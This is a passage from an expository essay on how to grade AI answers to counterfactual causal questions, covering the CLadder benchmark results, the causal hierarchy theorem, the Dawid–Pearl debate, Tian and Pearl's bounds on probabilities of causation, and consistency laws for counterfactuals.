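Those results concern transfer from the real world to an invented one, but an AI trained in simulations would need to transfer what it learned in the opposite direction. Freeciv has fixed rules, and its computer players follow scripts. A model could learn exactly how those players respond to a rich neighbor and still be wrong about every real government. Vashishtha and colleagues' supervised models lost most of their advantage when the programs contained more hidden inputs, which is a much smaller change than moving from a game to a real country.

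Making the simulation more realistic may not solve this. In the climate experiments described earlier, simulated people whose answers looked more realistic did not give more accurate effects. A simulation also contains its builders' beliefs about what causes what. If economists build a simulated economy in which raising the minimum wage always reduces employment, an AI trained in it will learn this rule and score perfectly on new questions from the same simulation.

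### What a decisive test would look like

Randomized trials could test whether skill in invented worlds carries over to the real one. Researchers could measure how well many models predict the effects of interventions in invented worlds, then have the same models forecast the effects in unpublished trials, as Vivalt did. If skill carries over, models with smaller errors in the first test should have smaller errors in the second, even among models of similar general capability.

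That comparison would need more models than exist. If the remaining correlation were about 0.16, researchers would need around 300 models for an 80% chance of detecting it. A training experiment would be more practical. Researchers could take identical copies of one model, train half to predict the effects of interventions in invented worlds, and give the other half equal practice at plain forecasts in the same worlds. Both groups would then forecast the results of the same unpublished trials.

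If the first group did better on the trials, practice with interventions would be the likely reason, because both groups would have started from the same model and seen the same worlds. If it did better only on new invented worlds, the skill would not have carried over to the trials. The researchers would need several copies in each group, since training the same model twice can give somewhat different results. They would also need several kinds of invented world, since a failure with Freeciv alone might only show that Freeciv is poor training material.

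Trials can't check answers about individual counterfactuals. The closest thing to a real answer key for them is a recorded run of working software. A company could take a model trained on programs with hidden inputs and ask it what the company's agent would have done in a particular run if one tool had returned a different result. The company could then restore that run with the same random numbers, change the tool's result, and see what the agent does. The question would come from the real world, but it would still be about a machine that can be restarted.

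## Marking answers against an assumed causal model

Researchers can mark an AI's answer about a real patient by assuming some rules, calculating what would have happened under them, and comparing the answer with the result. They have to assume rules because real patients, unlike the programs with hidden inputs, don't come with a full set.

### Calculating one counterfactual

In a structural causal model, such rules are equations, one for each observed variable. In the full definition by Bareinboim and colleagues, the equations include both direct causes and background variables, which stand for everything else that affects the observed variables. A probability distribution describes how the background variables vary from case to case.

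Take an invented model of exam scores:

score = 50 + 5 × (hours of study) + u

The background term u covers everything else that affects a student's score, such as talent and sleep, and it averages zero. Mia studied for 2 hours and scored 66. It takes three steps to work out what she would have scored with 4 hours:

1. Infer the background term from what happened. Since 66 = 50 + 10 + u, u must be 6.
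2. Change the action. Set the hours to 4 and keep u at 6.
3. Recompute the outcome. The score is 50 + 20 + 6 = 76.

Researchers call these steps abduction, action and prediction. We would expect a student we knew nothing about to score 70 after 4 hours. The other 6 points come from what we inferred about Mia from her actual result.

What happened usually only narrows down the possible background conditions, so the answer is a probability. Bareinboim and colleagues invent a disease that a quarter of patients naturally resist. With a certain drug, all resistant patients survive and all the others die. Without it, 70% of resistant patients and 30% of the others survive. Doctors can't see resistance, but they give the drug mostly to patients with high blood pressure, which only resistant patients have.

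Would the drug have saved the patients who went without it and died? They make up 48.3% of all patients, and resistant patients who went without it and died make up 1.05%. The first step therefore lowers the chance that such a patient was resistant from 25% to 2.2%. Since only resistant patients survive on the drug, it would have saved 2.2% of them. Similar-sounding questions about the same drug have very different answers:

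| Patients | Survival with the drug |
|---|---|
| Those whose doctors chose to give it | 74% |
| Everyone, if everyone got it | 25% |
| Those who went without it and died, if they had got it | 2% |

### Turning causal models into exam questions

Zhijing Jin and colleagues released the CLadder benchmark in 2023 to test whether language models can do such calculations. As *RE-IMAGINE* (2025) describes it, each question starts from a causal graph, a diagram of which variables affect which. A program calculates a yes-or-no answer from the graph and its probabilities, and a template turns the problem into words.

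Vamosi (2025), in *CRAwDAD*, gives an example in which talent and hard work both affect whether a student gets into an elite institution. Among admitted students, the correlation between talent and hard work is −0.66. The correct answer to the question "Does talent affect hard work?" is no. The correlation arises because students who got in without much talent had probably worked hard.

The original dataset has 10,112 questions, of which 3,160 are about associations, 3,160 about interventions and 3,792 about counterfactuals. To stop models from relying on general knowledge, some questions swap in an unrelated cause, such as a full moon that affects vaccination rates. Others use made-up words, as in "zory affects gwet".

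Early models did poorly on these questions, half of which can be answered correctly by guessing. GPT-3.5 scored 52.2%, according to *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026), and GPT-4 scored 62.0%. A prompt that led GPT-4 through the steps of the calculation raised its score to 70.4%, but its accuracy on the counterfactual questions rose only from 60.55% to 62.05%. In 2025, Vamosi tested two small open reasoning models, which scored 84% and 78% overall but only 72% and 68% on counterfactual questions. When the two models criticized each other's answers, both reached about 80% on those questions. For comparison, three trained graduate students scored 94.8% on 100 questions of all kinds.

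The best recent models do about as well as the students. Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, used CLadder's program to generate 9,866 new questions. With reasoning turned on, GPT-5.5 scored 94.7% on them and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 93.5%. Clarke and colleagues also trained a random forest, a simple statistical method, on superficial features of the questions, such as their length, certain words and the first two probabilities.

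| Question type | What it asks | Random forest | GPT-5.5 with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal probability | How likely is the outcome overall? | 93.8% | 98.9% |
| Correlation | Is the outcome likelier when we observe something else? | 90.4% | 94.2% |
| Explaining away | Does one cause become less likely once we know of another? | 92.2% | 98.3% |
| Collider bias | Does a correlation within a selected group show an effect? | 100.0% | 94.5% |
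| Backdoor adjustment | Should we compare cases overall or group by group? | 62.2% | 92.4% |
| Average treatment effect | Would the action make the outcome likelier? | 96.8% | 99.6% |
| Effect of treatment on the treated | Did the action make it likelier for those who took it? | 99.0% | 88.6% |
| Natural direct effect | How much of the effect bypasses an intermediate step? | 81.2% | 89.6% |
| Natural indirect effect | How much of the effect goes through that step? | 81.5% | 93.3% |
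| Deterministic counterfactual | What would have happened in this case, given fixed rules? | 48.6% | 94.0% |
| All questions | | 86.8% | 94.7% |

The random forest does no causal reasoning, so its 86.8% shows that many answers can be predicted from patterns in the questions. For collider bias, CLadder's program doesn't use the causal graph and sets the answer by whether the question asks if one thing "affects" or "does not affect" another. Comparing the first two probabilities is enough to answer many questions about average effects.

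Clarke and colleagues think language models most likely learned these patterns from copies of CLadder in their training data. When they deleted the causal graph and the background statement from the questions, the scores of five leading models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. The models still scored well above 50% even when the questions lacked numbers needed to calculate the answer.

That explanation doesn't fit every type of question. On deterministic counterfactuals, the random forest did no better than guessing, while GPT-5.5 got 94% right. Clarke and colleagues also report that leading models scored only about 50% on CounterBench, a similar benchmark, but with a one-word prompt that may have lowered the scores. Today's models can probably do the calculation for simple cases, but CLadder's overall score is a poor measure of how well they do it.

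### Two models that no trial can tell apart

CLadder supplies the causal model in the question, so the right answer is not in dispute. For a real patient, the grader has to choose a model, and several may fit the same evidence, as the two possible tables for the four patients did.

Suppose a patient's recovery depends on a fair coin, which stands for all background factors. In model A, the patient recovers on heads, with or without treatment. In model B, the patient recovers on heads without treatment and on tails with it.

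| Model | Coin | With treatment | Without treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Heads | Recovers | Recovers |
| A | Tails | Doesn't recover | Doesn't recover |
| B | Heads | Doesn't recover | Recovers |
| B | Tails | Recovers | Doesn't recover |

Under either model, half of the treated patients and half of the untreated patients recover, however large the trial. If a treated patient recovered, the coin must have landed heads under model A, so the patient would have recovered anyway, but tails under model B, so the patient would not have recovered without the treatment.

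An AI that answers "would have recovered anyway" gets full marks from a grader who assumes model A and none from a grader who assumes model B. Both graders can do the three steps perfectly and cite the same trials.

### The causal hierarchy theorem

The two models illustrate the causal hierarchy theorem, the result by Bareinboim and colleagues mentioned earlier that data from one layer of causal questions almost never settle questions in the layers above. Here "almost never" means that if someone draws a structural causal model at random from any smooth distribution over the possible models, then with probability 1 even the results of every possible experiment on it would leave some counterfactual questions open.

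The proof changes a model in a way that no experiment can detect. It takes two background states that lead to different responses to an action and swaps those responses with some small probability. The overall frequency of each response stays the same, but the responses to different actions are paired differently in individual cases. Model B is an extreme version of this, made by always swapping model A's responses to treatment between heads and tails and leaving its responses without treatment alone.

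There are exceptions, such as a light that is on exactly when its switch is on. Experiments on the light always give the same result, so there is no hidden luck to infer, and the experiments also settle the counterfactual questions. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) explains that researchers usually get around the theorem by considering only models that satisfy certain assumptions. The exam model, for instance, assumes that an extra hour adds 5 points for every student. *What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested* (2012) points out that data can settle every counterfactual question if all the equations are linear like this one. But the data may not show whether an extra hour helps every student equally.

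The theorem also doesn't establish how far apart the possible answers are. Swapping responses with a tiny probability changes the answer only slightly, so in some cases all the models that fit the evidence may give nearly the same answer.

### Dawid's case against counterfactuals

The statistician Philip Dawid (2000), in *Causal Inference without Counterfactuals*, argued that causal inference should avoid counterfactual quantities because nobody can observe them or check the assumptions analysts make about them, although the conclusions may depend on those assumptions. Models A and B break a rule he proposed, called Jeffreys's Law, under which models that no observation can tell apart should lead to the same conclusions.

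Dawid also objected to the idea that each patient's response to each treatment is already fixed before anyone observes it. In *A Conversation with A. Philip Dawid* (2023), he said that when you think you have an answer, you may be "just getting out some arbitrary assumptions you put in". If he is right, a grader who marks an AI's answer about a single patient is mostly checking whether the AI shares the grader's assumptions.

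People can make many decisions without answering counterfactual questions. Dawid (2021), in *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality*, treats causal inference as "assisted decision-making", using outside data to help people choose an action. Someone with a headache needs to know the chances of relief with and without aspirin, and trials can measure both. The choice doesn't depend on how the two outcomes are related in the same person.

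Dawid and Musio's *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects* (2021) distinguishes this from asking whether the aspirin was the reason a headache went away. Dawid has never fully dismissed the second kind of question. In the 2023 interview, he said it annoyed him that he hadn't been able to escape counterfactuals.

### Pearl's reply

Pearl (2000), in *The Logic of Counterfactuals in Causal Inference*, replied that counterfactuals are as testable as scientific laws. Ohm's law implies what the voltage across a resistor would have been if the current had been twice as large. No one can measure the voltage at both currents at once, but physicists can test the law by changing the current.

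Pearl called Dawid's warning "either empty or self-contradictory". He argued that wrong assumptions do no harm unless the counterfactual conclusion has practical consequences, in which case people can test the assumptions by seeing how decisions based on them turn out. For example, the claim that aspirin cured someone's headache implies that aspirin is more likely than average to help that person next time. Researchers can test this by following people through many headaches, as long as those people's characteristics stay the same. They can also test some common assumptions, such as that a treatment never makes anyone worse, by comparing trials with ordinary records.

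Pearl argued that giving up counterfactuals to avoid unanswerable questions was like banning division to avoid dividing by zero. He wanted scientists to be free to use unobservable quantities in their theories, as long as the questions they finally ask are testable. *What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested* adds that only counterfactual analysis can show which counterfactuals are testable and what extra assumptions the others need.

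Pearl's aspirin test would sometimes distinguish model A from model B. Suppose the illness keeps coming back, and each patient goes through it both with and without the treatment. If the coin stands for something lasting, such as a gene, each patient recovers both times or neither time under model A, and exactly once under model B. But if a new coin toss decides each episode, half of the episodes end in recovery under both models, with or without treatment, so no number of episodes would be enough to distinguish the models.

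Dawid's objection is therefore strongest for events that can't be repeated under the same conditions, such as deaths and wars. Practical consequences don't always expose a mistake either. A court may order a drug company to pay damages because it concludes that a patient would have lived without the drug, but nothing that happens later will show whether that conclusion was true.

*A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) takes a position between the two. It agrees with Dawid that claims about how a patient's two potential outcomes are related are metaphysical, but holds that claims about each outcome separately are not, because experiments can test them.

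### Published studies as an answer key

In *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong*, Yanjie He (2026) built an answer key for real questions from published research. The benchmark has 40 policy cases from 11 countries, each with at least one peer-reviewed study that found a clear increase, decrease or lack of effect. In 21 cases, the finding contradicts what most people would expect. For example, more parents came late after a daycare center introduced fines for late pickup.

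Four models answered each question ten times under each of five prompts, giving 8,000 answers. They were right 79.6% of the time, ranging from 67.6% for GPT-4.1 to 96.3% for GPT-5.2. On questions with three possible answers, asking the models to reason step by step raised accuracy by 26.7 percentage points when the finding was obvious, but only by 13.8 points when it was counterintuitive. When the prompt included a made-up claim that analysts agreed the policy had no effect, overall accuracy fell to 57.1%.

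The overall score makes the models look better than they are because 14 of the 40 cases were yes-or-no questions. The models got 98.7% of those right, but the correct answer was "no" in at least 13 of them, so always answering "no" would have scored at least 93%. The models scored 69.3% on the other 26 cases.

He deliberately chose studies prominent enough to be in the models' training data. Accuracy had no clear relationship with a study's citation count, which he takes as evidence that the models weren't just recalling results. That evidence is weak because there were only 40 cases, all prominent.

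The answer key also depends on assumptions. Some of the studies were randomized trials, but others used methods such as difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a place that adopted a policy with the change in a place that didn't. This gives the policy's effect only if both places would have changed equally without it, which is a counterfactual that nobody can observe. Even when the assumption holds, the key records only the direction of an average effect.

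### Judging the reasoning instead

In *The Illusion of What If*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) used a benchmark with no answer key. WhatIfBench has 220 open-ended questions about science, history and society, such as what would have happened if smartphones had never become widespread. The questions came from sources including Quora and an alternate-history forum.

GPT-5.4 breaks each answer into claims and measures the share of causal links between them that the text clearly supports. It also scores the answer on criteria written for that question, such as keeping to the premise, covering the main mechanisms and handling uncertainty. The final score is the average of the two. GPT-5.5 scored highest of the six models with 64.6 out of 100, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 with 59.1, and the lowest score was 52.0. Among answers that scored below 60, the most common fault was a missing or unsupported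 step between cause and effect.

The final scores correlated at 0.83 with those of human judges, compared with 0.94 between the judges themselves. This shows that GPT-5.4 can apply the criteria much as people do. It doesn't show that high-scoring answers are true, because the human judges couldn't observe a world without smartphones either. If one AI argued well that people would have spent far less time online, and another argued well that they would have spent just as much time online using laptops, both could score highly, although they can't both be right. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their scores don't settle what is causally true.

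Such grading is still useful for finding answers that don't justify their conclusions. Unlike WhatIfBench, He's benchmark can also identify well-argued answers that are wrong, but only on the few questions researchers have already studied.

### Marking against several models at once

When nobody knows which causal model is right, a grader could use all the models that fit the evidence and penalize an answer only if it is wrong under every one. This comes close to following Jeffreys's Law, because no one loses marks over a difference that the evidence can't settle. Pearl might have accepted this approach too. He interpreted the law as requiring the data and assumptions to determine the answer to any question analysts ask, and said analysts would welcome that requirement.

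In the coin example, the grader would accept both "would have recovered anyway" and its opposite, but penalize a claim that the treatment raises the recovery rate by 20 percentage points. The grader could mark more strictly if, in a large trial, half of the treated patients recovered and none of the untreated ones did. Under every model that fits this result, a treated patient who recovered would not have recovered without the treatment, so the grader could mark down an AI that said otherwise.

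The list of models should also include mixtures, in which some patients follow model A and others follow model B. An AI that considers A and B equally likely should say there is a 50% chance the patient would have recovered anyway. Neither model gives that answer by itself, so a grader who used only those two would reject the most sensible response. The mixtures fit the trials as well as A and B do, and together allow any probability from 0 to 100%.

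A list that is too short can also make an answer look certain when it isn't. If every model of the kidney stone operations leaves out the patients' frailty, they may all agree and still be wrong. If the list is too long, it may include biologically absurd models, and almost any answer will pass. Someone has to decide which models are reasonable, so the grader's assumptions still matter, although they are easier to see and dispute in a list than in a single answer key.

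Even with a good list, this kind of marking doesn't discourage overconfidence. An AI that is certain the patient would have recovered anyway gets the same mark as one that explains why nobody can tell. The exact-match rule that Vashishtha and colleagues used for programs with hidden inputs would avoid this. Under that rule, an answer about the patient in the coin example would get full marks only if it said that the trials are consistent with either outcome.

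A grader could also ask the AI to state the assumption its answer depends on. For example, the AI might say, "If the treatment never prevents a recovery, this patient would have recovered anyway." That statement is correct because if the treatment prevents no recoveries and the recovery rates are equal, it can't cause any recoveries either. The grader can check this by calculation without knowing which model is true, and a doctor can judge whether the assumption is reasonable for that treatment.

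## Limits that data place on individual counterfactuals

A grader who wants to accept every answer that fits the evidence only needs to calculate the lowest and highest answers that any possible causal model could give, and doesn't have to list all the models. In the coin example those limits were 0% and 100%, which ruled nothing out, but other data can rule out a lot.

Researchers have worked out such limits for two quantities that Pearl called probabilities of causation. The probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS) is the share of people who would have the outcome with the action and would not have it without:

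PNS = P(Y(1) = 1 and Y(0) = 0)

For a treatment, this is the share of patients it would help. The probability of necessity (PN) is about people who took the action and had the outcome. It is the chance that they would not have had the outcome otherwise:

PN = P(Y(0) = 0 | action taken, Y = 1)

In the four-patient example, the drug helps Ben and Dan, so PNS, the share of patients who would recover with the drug but not without it, is 1/2. Of the three patients who would recover with the drug, one would also recover without it, so PN, the probability that a patient who recovered on the drug needed it to recover, is 2/3.

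The average effect of a treatment may not show what share of people it helps. *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (Maringgele, 2025) describes a hypothetical school program that benefits between 12% and 23% of students but harms others, so its average effect is about zero.

### What a trial allows

Suppose 70% of patients in a trial recover with a treatment and 40% recover without it. Every patient belongs to one of four types, and the last two columns show the most extreme mixtures that fit the trial:

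| Type | With treatment | Without treatment | Fewest helped | Most helped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovers either way | Recovers | Recovers | 40% | 10% |
| Helped | Recovers | Doesn't recover | 30% | 60% |
| Harmed | Doesn't recover | Recovers | 0% | 30% |
| Recovers neither way | Doesn't recover | Doesn't recover | 30% | 0% |

Patients who would recover either way are in both the 70% who recover with the treatment and the 40% who recover without it. The rest of the 70% are patients the treatment helps, and the rest of the 40% are patients it harms, so the share helped minus the share harmed is 30%. The share harmed can't be negative, so the treatment helps at least 30% of patients. It helps at most 60%, because everyone it helps is among the 60% who would not recover without it.

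The same reasoning gives a range of 1/2 to 3/4 for the four patients, whose recovery rates were 3/4 and 1/4. Of the two tables that no trial could distinguish, one gives 1/2 and the other gives 3/4.

### Adding people who chose for themselves

Suppose we also have records of similar patients who decided for themselves whether to take the treatment. Half chose it, and 90% of them recovered. Of the half who declined it, 70% recovered. *Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2013, an online copy of a paper from 2000) shows how to combine such records with a trial.

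According to the trial, 40% of all patients would recover if nobody got the treatment. Half of the patients declined it, and 70% of them recovered, which accounts for 35 of those 40 percentage points. The other 5 points must come from the patients who chose it, so only 10% of them would have recovered without it. Similarly, 70% of all patients would recover if everyone got the treatment. The patients who chose it account for 45 of those 70 points. The remaining 25 must come from those who declined it, so 50% of them would have recovered with it.

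| Group | Recovery with treatment | Recovery without treatment | Share helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose treatment | 90% (observed) | 10% (calculated) | 80% to 90% |
| Declined treatment | 50% (calculated) | 70% (observed) | 0% to 30% |
| All patients | 70% | 40% | 40% to 60% |

The last column applies the trial reasoning to each group separately and then averages the two results. Tian and Pearl's formula gives the same result without separating the groups. Here P(Y = 1) is the recovery rate among everyone who chose for themselves, 0.45 + 0.35 = 0.80.

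| The lower limit is the largest of | Value |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| P(Y(1) = 1) − P(Y(0) = 1) | 0.70 − 0.40 = 0.30 |
| P(Y = 1) − P(Y(0) = 1) | 0.80 − 0.40 = **0.40** |
| P(Y(1) = 1) − P(Y = 1) | 0.70 − 0.80 = −0.10 |

| The upper limit is the smallest of | Value |
|---|---|
| P(Y(1) = 1) | 0.70 |
| P(Y(0) = 0) | **0.60** |
| P(treated and recovered) + P(untreated and not recovered) | 0.45 + 0.15 = **0.60** |
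| P(Y(1) = 1) − P(Y(0) = 1) + P(treated and not recovered) + P(untreated and recovered) | 0.70 − 0.40 + 0.05 + 0.35 = 0.70 |

These limits are sharp, meaning that every value between them fits the data, so no analysis of the same figures could narrow the range. *Unified Sharp Bounds on Probabilities of Causation* (Shu and Li, 2026) proves that similar formulas are sharp for any number of treatments and outcomes. Researchers had previously confirmed this only by computer, for up to four of each. The standard program for checking it needs a hundred billion unknowns for ten of each.

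Shu and Li also explain that the extra records add information only if people's choices are related to how they would respond. If 70% of those who chose treatment and 40% of those who declined it had recovered, just as in the trial, the range would have stayed at 30% to 60%. When the records do narrow the range, they do so because of confounding, which would bias a simple comparison of treated and untreated patients.

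The records alone would give a range of 0% to 60%. *Optimal Experiments for Partial Causal Effect Identification* (2026) starts from ranges like this and rates a possible experiment by how much it would reduce the worst-case width of the ranges.

### Whether the treatment caused one recovery

Among patients who chose the treatment, 90% recover with it and 10% would have recovered without it. At least 80 of every 90 who recovered would therefore not have recovered without the treatment, so PN for such a patient is between 89% and 100%. For a trial participant who was assigned the treatment and recovered, PN is between 30/70 and 60/70, or 43% to 86%. The two ranges don't overlap, although both patients took the same treatment and recovered. Anyone who asks an AI about such a patient therefore has to specify whether the patient chose the treatment or was assigned it.

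According to Tian and Pearl, courts applying the "more probable than not" standard have often required that the action at least double the risk of the outcome. Without confounding, PN is at least 1 − 1/RR, where RR is the ratio of the two rates, so a ratio above 2 guarantees a PN above 50%. But PN can also exceed 50% when the ratio is below 2. In the example, the ratio is only 1.75, yet the treatment almost certainly caused the chooser's recovery.

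Tian and Pearl invented a more extreme case, a lawsuit over a drug. In a trial, 16 of every 1,000 patients die with the drug and 14 without it, so the drug seems responsible for only one in eight deaths among its users. When patients decide for themselves, half take the drug, and 2 of every 1,000 users die, compared with 28 of every 1,000 non-users. Since non-users are half of all patients, their deaths amount to 14 per 1,000 patients overall. Based on the trial, that is the total death rate expected if nobody took the drug. None of the users would therefore have died without it, so PN is 100%.

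Tian and Pearl admit that they contrived these numbers, and the conclusion is very sensitive to small changes in them. If the trial's death rate without the drug were 15 per 1,000 instead of 14, the lower limit would drop from 100% to 0. With 1,000 people in the group without the drug, the standard error of that rate would be almost 4 per 1,000.

### If the treatment harms no one

The self-selection records rule out monotonicity, the common assumption that a treatment never makes anyone worse. If no one were harmed, the share helped would be exactly 70% − 40% = 30%, but the records imply that it is at least 40%. The trial data alone can't rule out the assumption.

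If the treatment harmed no one, the 80% of patients who recovered after choosing for themselves would also have recovered with the treatment, so treating everyone should cure at least 80%. In the trial it cured only 70%, so it must harm some patients. The harm is among the decliners, whose recovery rate would fall from 70% to 50% if they were treated. At least a fifth of them, or a tenth of all patients, would recover only if left untreated.

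Tian and Pearl turn this into a general test. If the assumption holds, the recovery rate in the records must lie between the two trial rates. The data can also fail the test because the trial recruited a different kind of patient. In that case the 40% to 60% range is unreliable too, because it depends on combining the two sources. Passing the test doesn't prove that the treatment is harmless to everyone.

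*Identification and Bounding of Joint Expectation over Potential Outcomes* (Kawakami and Tian, 2026) proposes a weaker assumption, which for yes-or-no outcomes is that the treatment either harms no one or helps no one. An analyst doesn't have to know in advance which is true. But this trial shows a benefit on average, so the weaker assumption also leads to 30% and fails for the same reason.

### How many voters a debate persuaded

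Jun and Lee (2026), in *Bounding the Effect of Persuasion with Monotonicity Assumptions*, used limits of this kind to reassess a study by Le Pennec and Pons of 56 televised election debates. Le Pennec and Pons used surveys that asked people how they intended to vote and, after the election, how they had voted. They found no discernible effect of the debates.

Jun and Lee kept the 42,136 respondents whose first interview fell within three days of a debate. They called a voter consistent if the two answers matched, and counted undecided voters as inconsistent. The treatment was having the first interview on the day of the debate or later, instead of before it. A persuaded voter is one who would be consistent if first interviewed after the debate but not if first interviewed before it, such as someone who made up their mind while watching.

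They made two assumptions. The first is a version of no harm: a debate never turns a consistent voter into an inconsistent one. The second is that the people interviewed later would have been at least as consistent as the others in any case, because the election was closer. The raw difference between the groups, about 80.6% against 79.9%, then overstates the debate's effect or gets it exactly right. This gives upper limits, while all the lower limits are zero:

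| Share of voters persuaded | Estimated upper limit | With sampling error (95%) |
|---|---|---|
| Among all voters | 0.68% | 1.60% |
| Among those who would be inconsistent without the debate | 3.37% | 7.91% |
| Among those who would be consistent with the debate | 0.84% | 1.98% |

The last row also gives the upper limit on PN. If a voter interviewed after the debate named the candidate they later voted for, the chance that the debate caused this match is probably below 2%.

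The assumptions do most of the work here. Putting the study's estimates into Jun and Lee's formulas gives these upper limits on the share of all voters persuaded, before sampling error:

| Assumptions | Upper limit |
|---|---|
| Neither | About 53% |
| Debates make no one inconsistent | About 53% |
| Later respondents are at least as consistent | About 20% |
| Both | 0.68% |

The second assumption is fairly safe over a few days, and the two groups had similar ages, incomes and education. The first is more doubtful. Jun and Lee see confusion as the main threat, since a debate could leave a decided voter unsure. A voter who switched candidates because of a debate, then switched back a week later, would also violate it. If there were many such voters, they could offset many persuaded ones, and the small difference between the groups would hide both.

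### A penalty for impossible answers

A grader can use limits like these to mark an AI's answers without knowing the correct ones. In the simplest scheme, the grader gives no penalty to an answer inside the range and penalizes an answer outside it by the squared distance to the nearest end. The grader should first widen the range to allow for sampling error, or the AI will lose marks for errors in the data.

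In the treatment example, suppose the trial had 1,000 people in each group and the records cover 2,000. The standard error of the lower limit is then about 1.8 points. Lowering that limit by 1.64 standard errors, or about 3 points, leaves a 5% chance that the true limit is lower still. The upper limit needs more care because two terms tie at 0.60, and the smaller of two noisy estimates tends to be too low. Raising it by 3 points is still enough, so the range becomes 37% to 63%.

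| AI's answer for the share helped | Distance outside the range | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 7 points | 0.0049 |
| 42% | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | 17 points | 0.0289 |

The first answer is a natural mistake because 30% is the average effect. An AI will give this answer and lose marks if it confuses the average effect with the share of people helped, or if it assumes without checking that the treatment harms no one.

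The limits of 89% and 100% apply to the average over everyone who chose the treatment and recovered. An AI that also knows a patient had only a mild illness might correctly answer 60% for that patient. To judge answers about particular patients, the grader should therefore ask about a representative sample of those who chose the treatment and recovered, average the AI's answers, and check whether the average falls within the limits.

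The scheme penalizes impossible answers but doesn't distinguish among possible ones. If the true share helped is 42%, an AI that answers 42% and one that answers 58% both get a perfect score. Unlike a proper scoring rule, the scheme gives an AI whose best estimate is 42% no incentive to report it. An AI with no medical knowledge could pass every time by calculating the range and answering with its midpoint. Training on this penalty alone would teach an AI only to avoid impossible answers.

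### Narrowing the range

A narrower range makes the test stricter. In the example, an AI that picked a number at random between 0% and 100% would pass about a quarter of the time.

Knowing more about the patients can narrow the range. Suppose half of the trial's patients are young, and 90% of them recover with treatment and 50% without. For the older half, the figures are 50% and 30%. The overall rates are still 70% and 40%. But the treatment helps 40% to 50% of the young and 20% to 50% of the old, so the trial alone now shows that it helps 30% to 50% of all patients, instead of 30% to 60%.

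Xie and Li (2026), in *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams*, offer a general way to use such facts when researchers know only part of the causal structure. A program searches all the possible mixtures of patient types for the smallest and largest share of patients the treatment helps. Each known fact, such as that the treatment can't affect a patient's age, excludes some mixtures. Researchers don't need data on all the traits together, so one study can supply the figures for age and another those for blood pressure.

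Xie and Li tested this on 1,000 simulated data sets for each setting:

| Information added | Tian and Pearl's range | Using the best single trait | Xie and Li's range |
|---|---|---|---|
| One trait | 21.4 points | 16.2 points | 16.2 points |
| Six traits | 39.7 points | 32.5 points | 31.7 points |
| One confounder and one intermediate step | 28.3 points | 24.2 points | 23.1 points |

The ranges shrink by about a fifth, mostly because of a single trait. Combining six traits gained less than one point over using the best one. Adding an intermediate step between treatment and outcome also makes the search harder, and the program can return an extreme that isn't the true one. This is a serious problem for marking, because the reported range could be too narrow and exclude a correct answer.

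Stronger assumptions narrow the range more. In *Probabilities of Causation for Continuous Outcomes*, Chaoge, Han and colleagues (2026) study outcomes such as blood pressure, where assuming that the treatment does no harm generally isn't enough to determine the answer. Under that assumption, a patient would have done no better without the treatment, but how much worse remains unknown. The researchers suggest assuming instead that people who would do well with the treatment also tend to do well without it.

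In the yes-or-no example, that assumption means that at least 0.7 × 0.4 = 28% of patients recover either way, so at most 42% are helped. The self-selection records set a lower limit of 40%, which leaves a range only two points wide. The range is this narrow because the data almost contradict the assumption. If the lower limit had been 43%, no possible value would have been left. A grader who saw only the final range might think the share is known precisely.

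### How much data the limits need

Cheng, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *General sample size analysis for probabilities of causation*, calculated how many people researchers need to estimate these limits. For the share helped, the worst-case margin of error at 95% confidence is

1.96 × √(1/m + 1/(4n)),

where m is the number of people in the trial, split equally between the two groups, and n is the number in the records. A margin of 5 points requires 1,921 of each, compared with 6,147 under an earlier method. A margin of 1 point requires about 48,000 of each.

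These numbers apply to every group for which a grader wants a separate range, so splitting patients by their traits quickly increases the total number of people needed. Wang and Li (2025), in *Estimating Probabilities of Causation with Machine Learning Models*, simulated a population with 15 recorded yes-or-no traits, which divide it into 32,768 groups. They used a guideline of 1,300 people per group from each source. Even with 50 million simulated people in the trial and 50 million in the records, only about 2,000 groups were large enough.

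Wang and Li trained a small neural network on those groups to predict the limits for all the others, and its average error was a little over 2 points. That would be accurate enough for many uses, but the simulation applied the same simple rules to every group. In real data, a rare combination of traits may be rare for a reason that also changes how people respond. A grader who penalizes an answer for falling outside the network's estimated limits for such a group may be doing so only because the estimate is wrong.

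## Checking whether an AI's counterfactual answers fit together

Numerical limits can rule out an answer only where somebody has collected the right data. Without data, a grader can still ask an AI several related questions and check whether the answers could all be true. If an AI says a patient would have recovered on a drug, and later says the same patient would have died on it, at least one answer is wrong, although the grader can't tell which.

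### Three laws of causal counterfactuals

In 1998, Pearl and David Galles published three laws that catch less obvious contradictions. Halpern (2000), in *Axiomatizing Causal Reasoning*, extended their work to more general causal models. The three laws hold in every structural causal model whose equations have exactly one solution no matter which variables we set.

Suppose X is the day of a party, W is whether Lena comes, and Y is whether Omar comes. Y(x) is the value Y would have if we set X to x, and Y(x, w) is the value it would have if we also set W to w. All the answers are about the same case, with the same background conditions.

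| Law | In symbols | At the party |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | X(x, w) = x | If the host moves the party to Friday, it is on Friday. |
| Composition | If W(x) = w and Y(x) = y, then Y(x, w) = y | If Lena and Omar would both come on Friday, Omar would still come if the host also made sure that Lena came. |
| Reversibility | If Y(x, w) = y and W(x, y) = w, then Y(x) = y | If on Friday making Lena come would bring Omar, and making Omar come would bring Lena, then Omar would come on Friday anyway. |

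Effectiveness means that a variable has whatever value we set it to. Composition means that setting a variable to the value it would have had anyway changes nothing. Composition also covers questions about what really happened because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the "if" part of a counterfactual can be true. In the example of the four patients, Ben took the drug and recovered, so an AI violates composition if it says he would not have recovered had he taken it.

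Composition also limits probabilities. Suppose an AI gives Lena a 90% chance of coming on Friday and Omar an 80% chance. If the host fetched Lena, that could change Omar's decision only in the 10% of cases where she would otherwise have stayed at home. The AI's probability that Omar would come if the host fetched Lena must therefore be between 70% and 90%.

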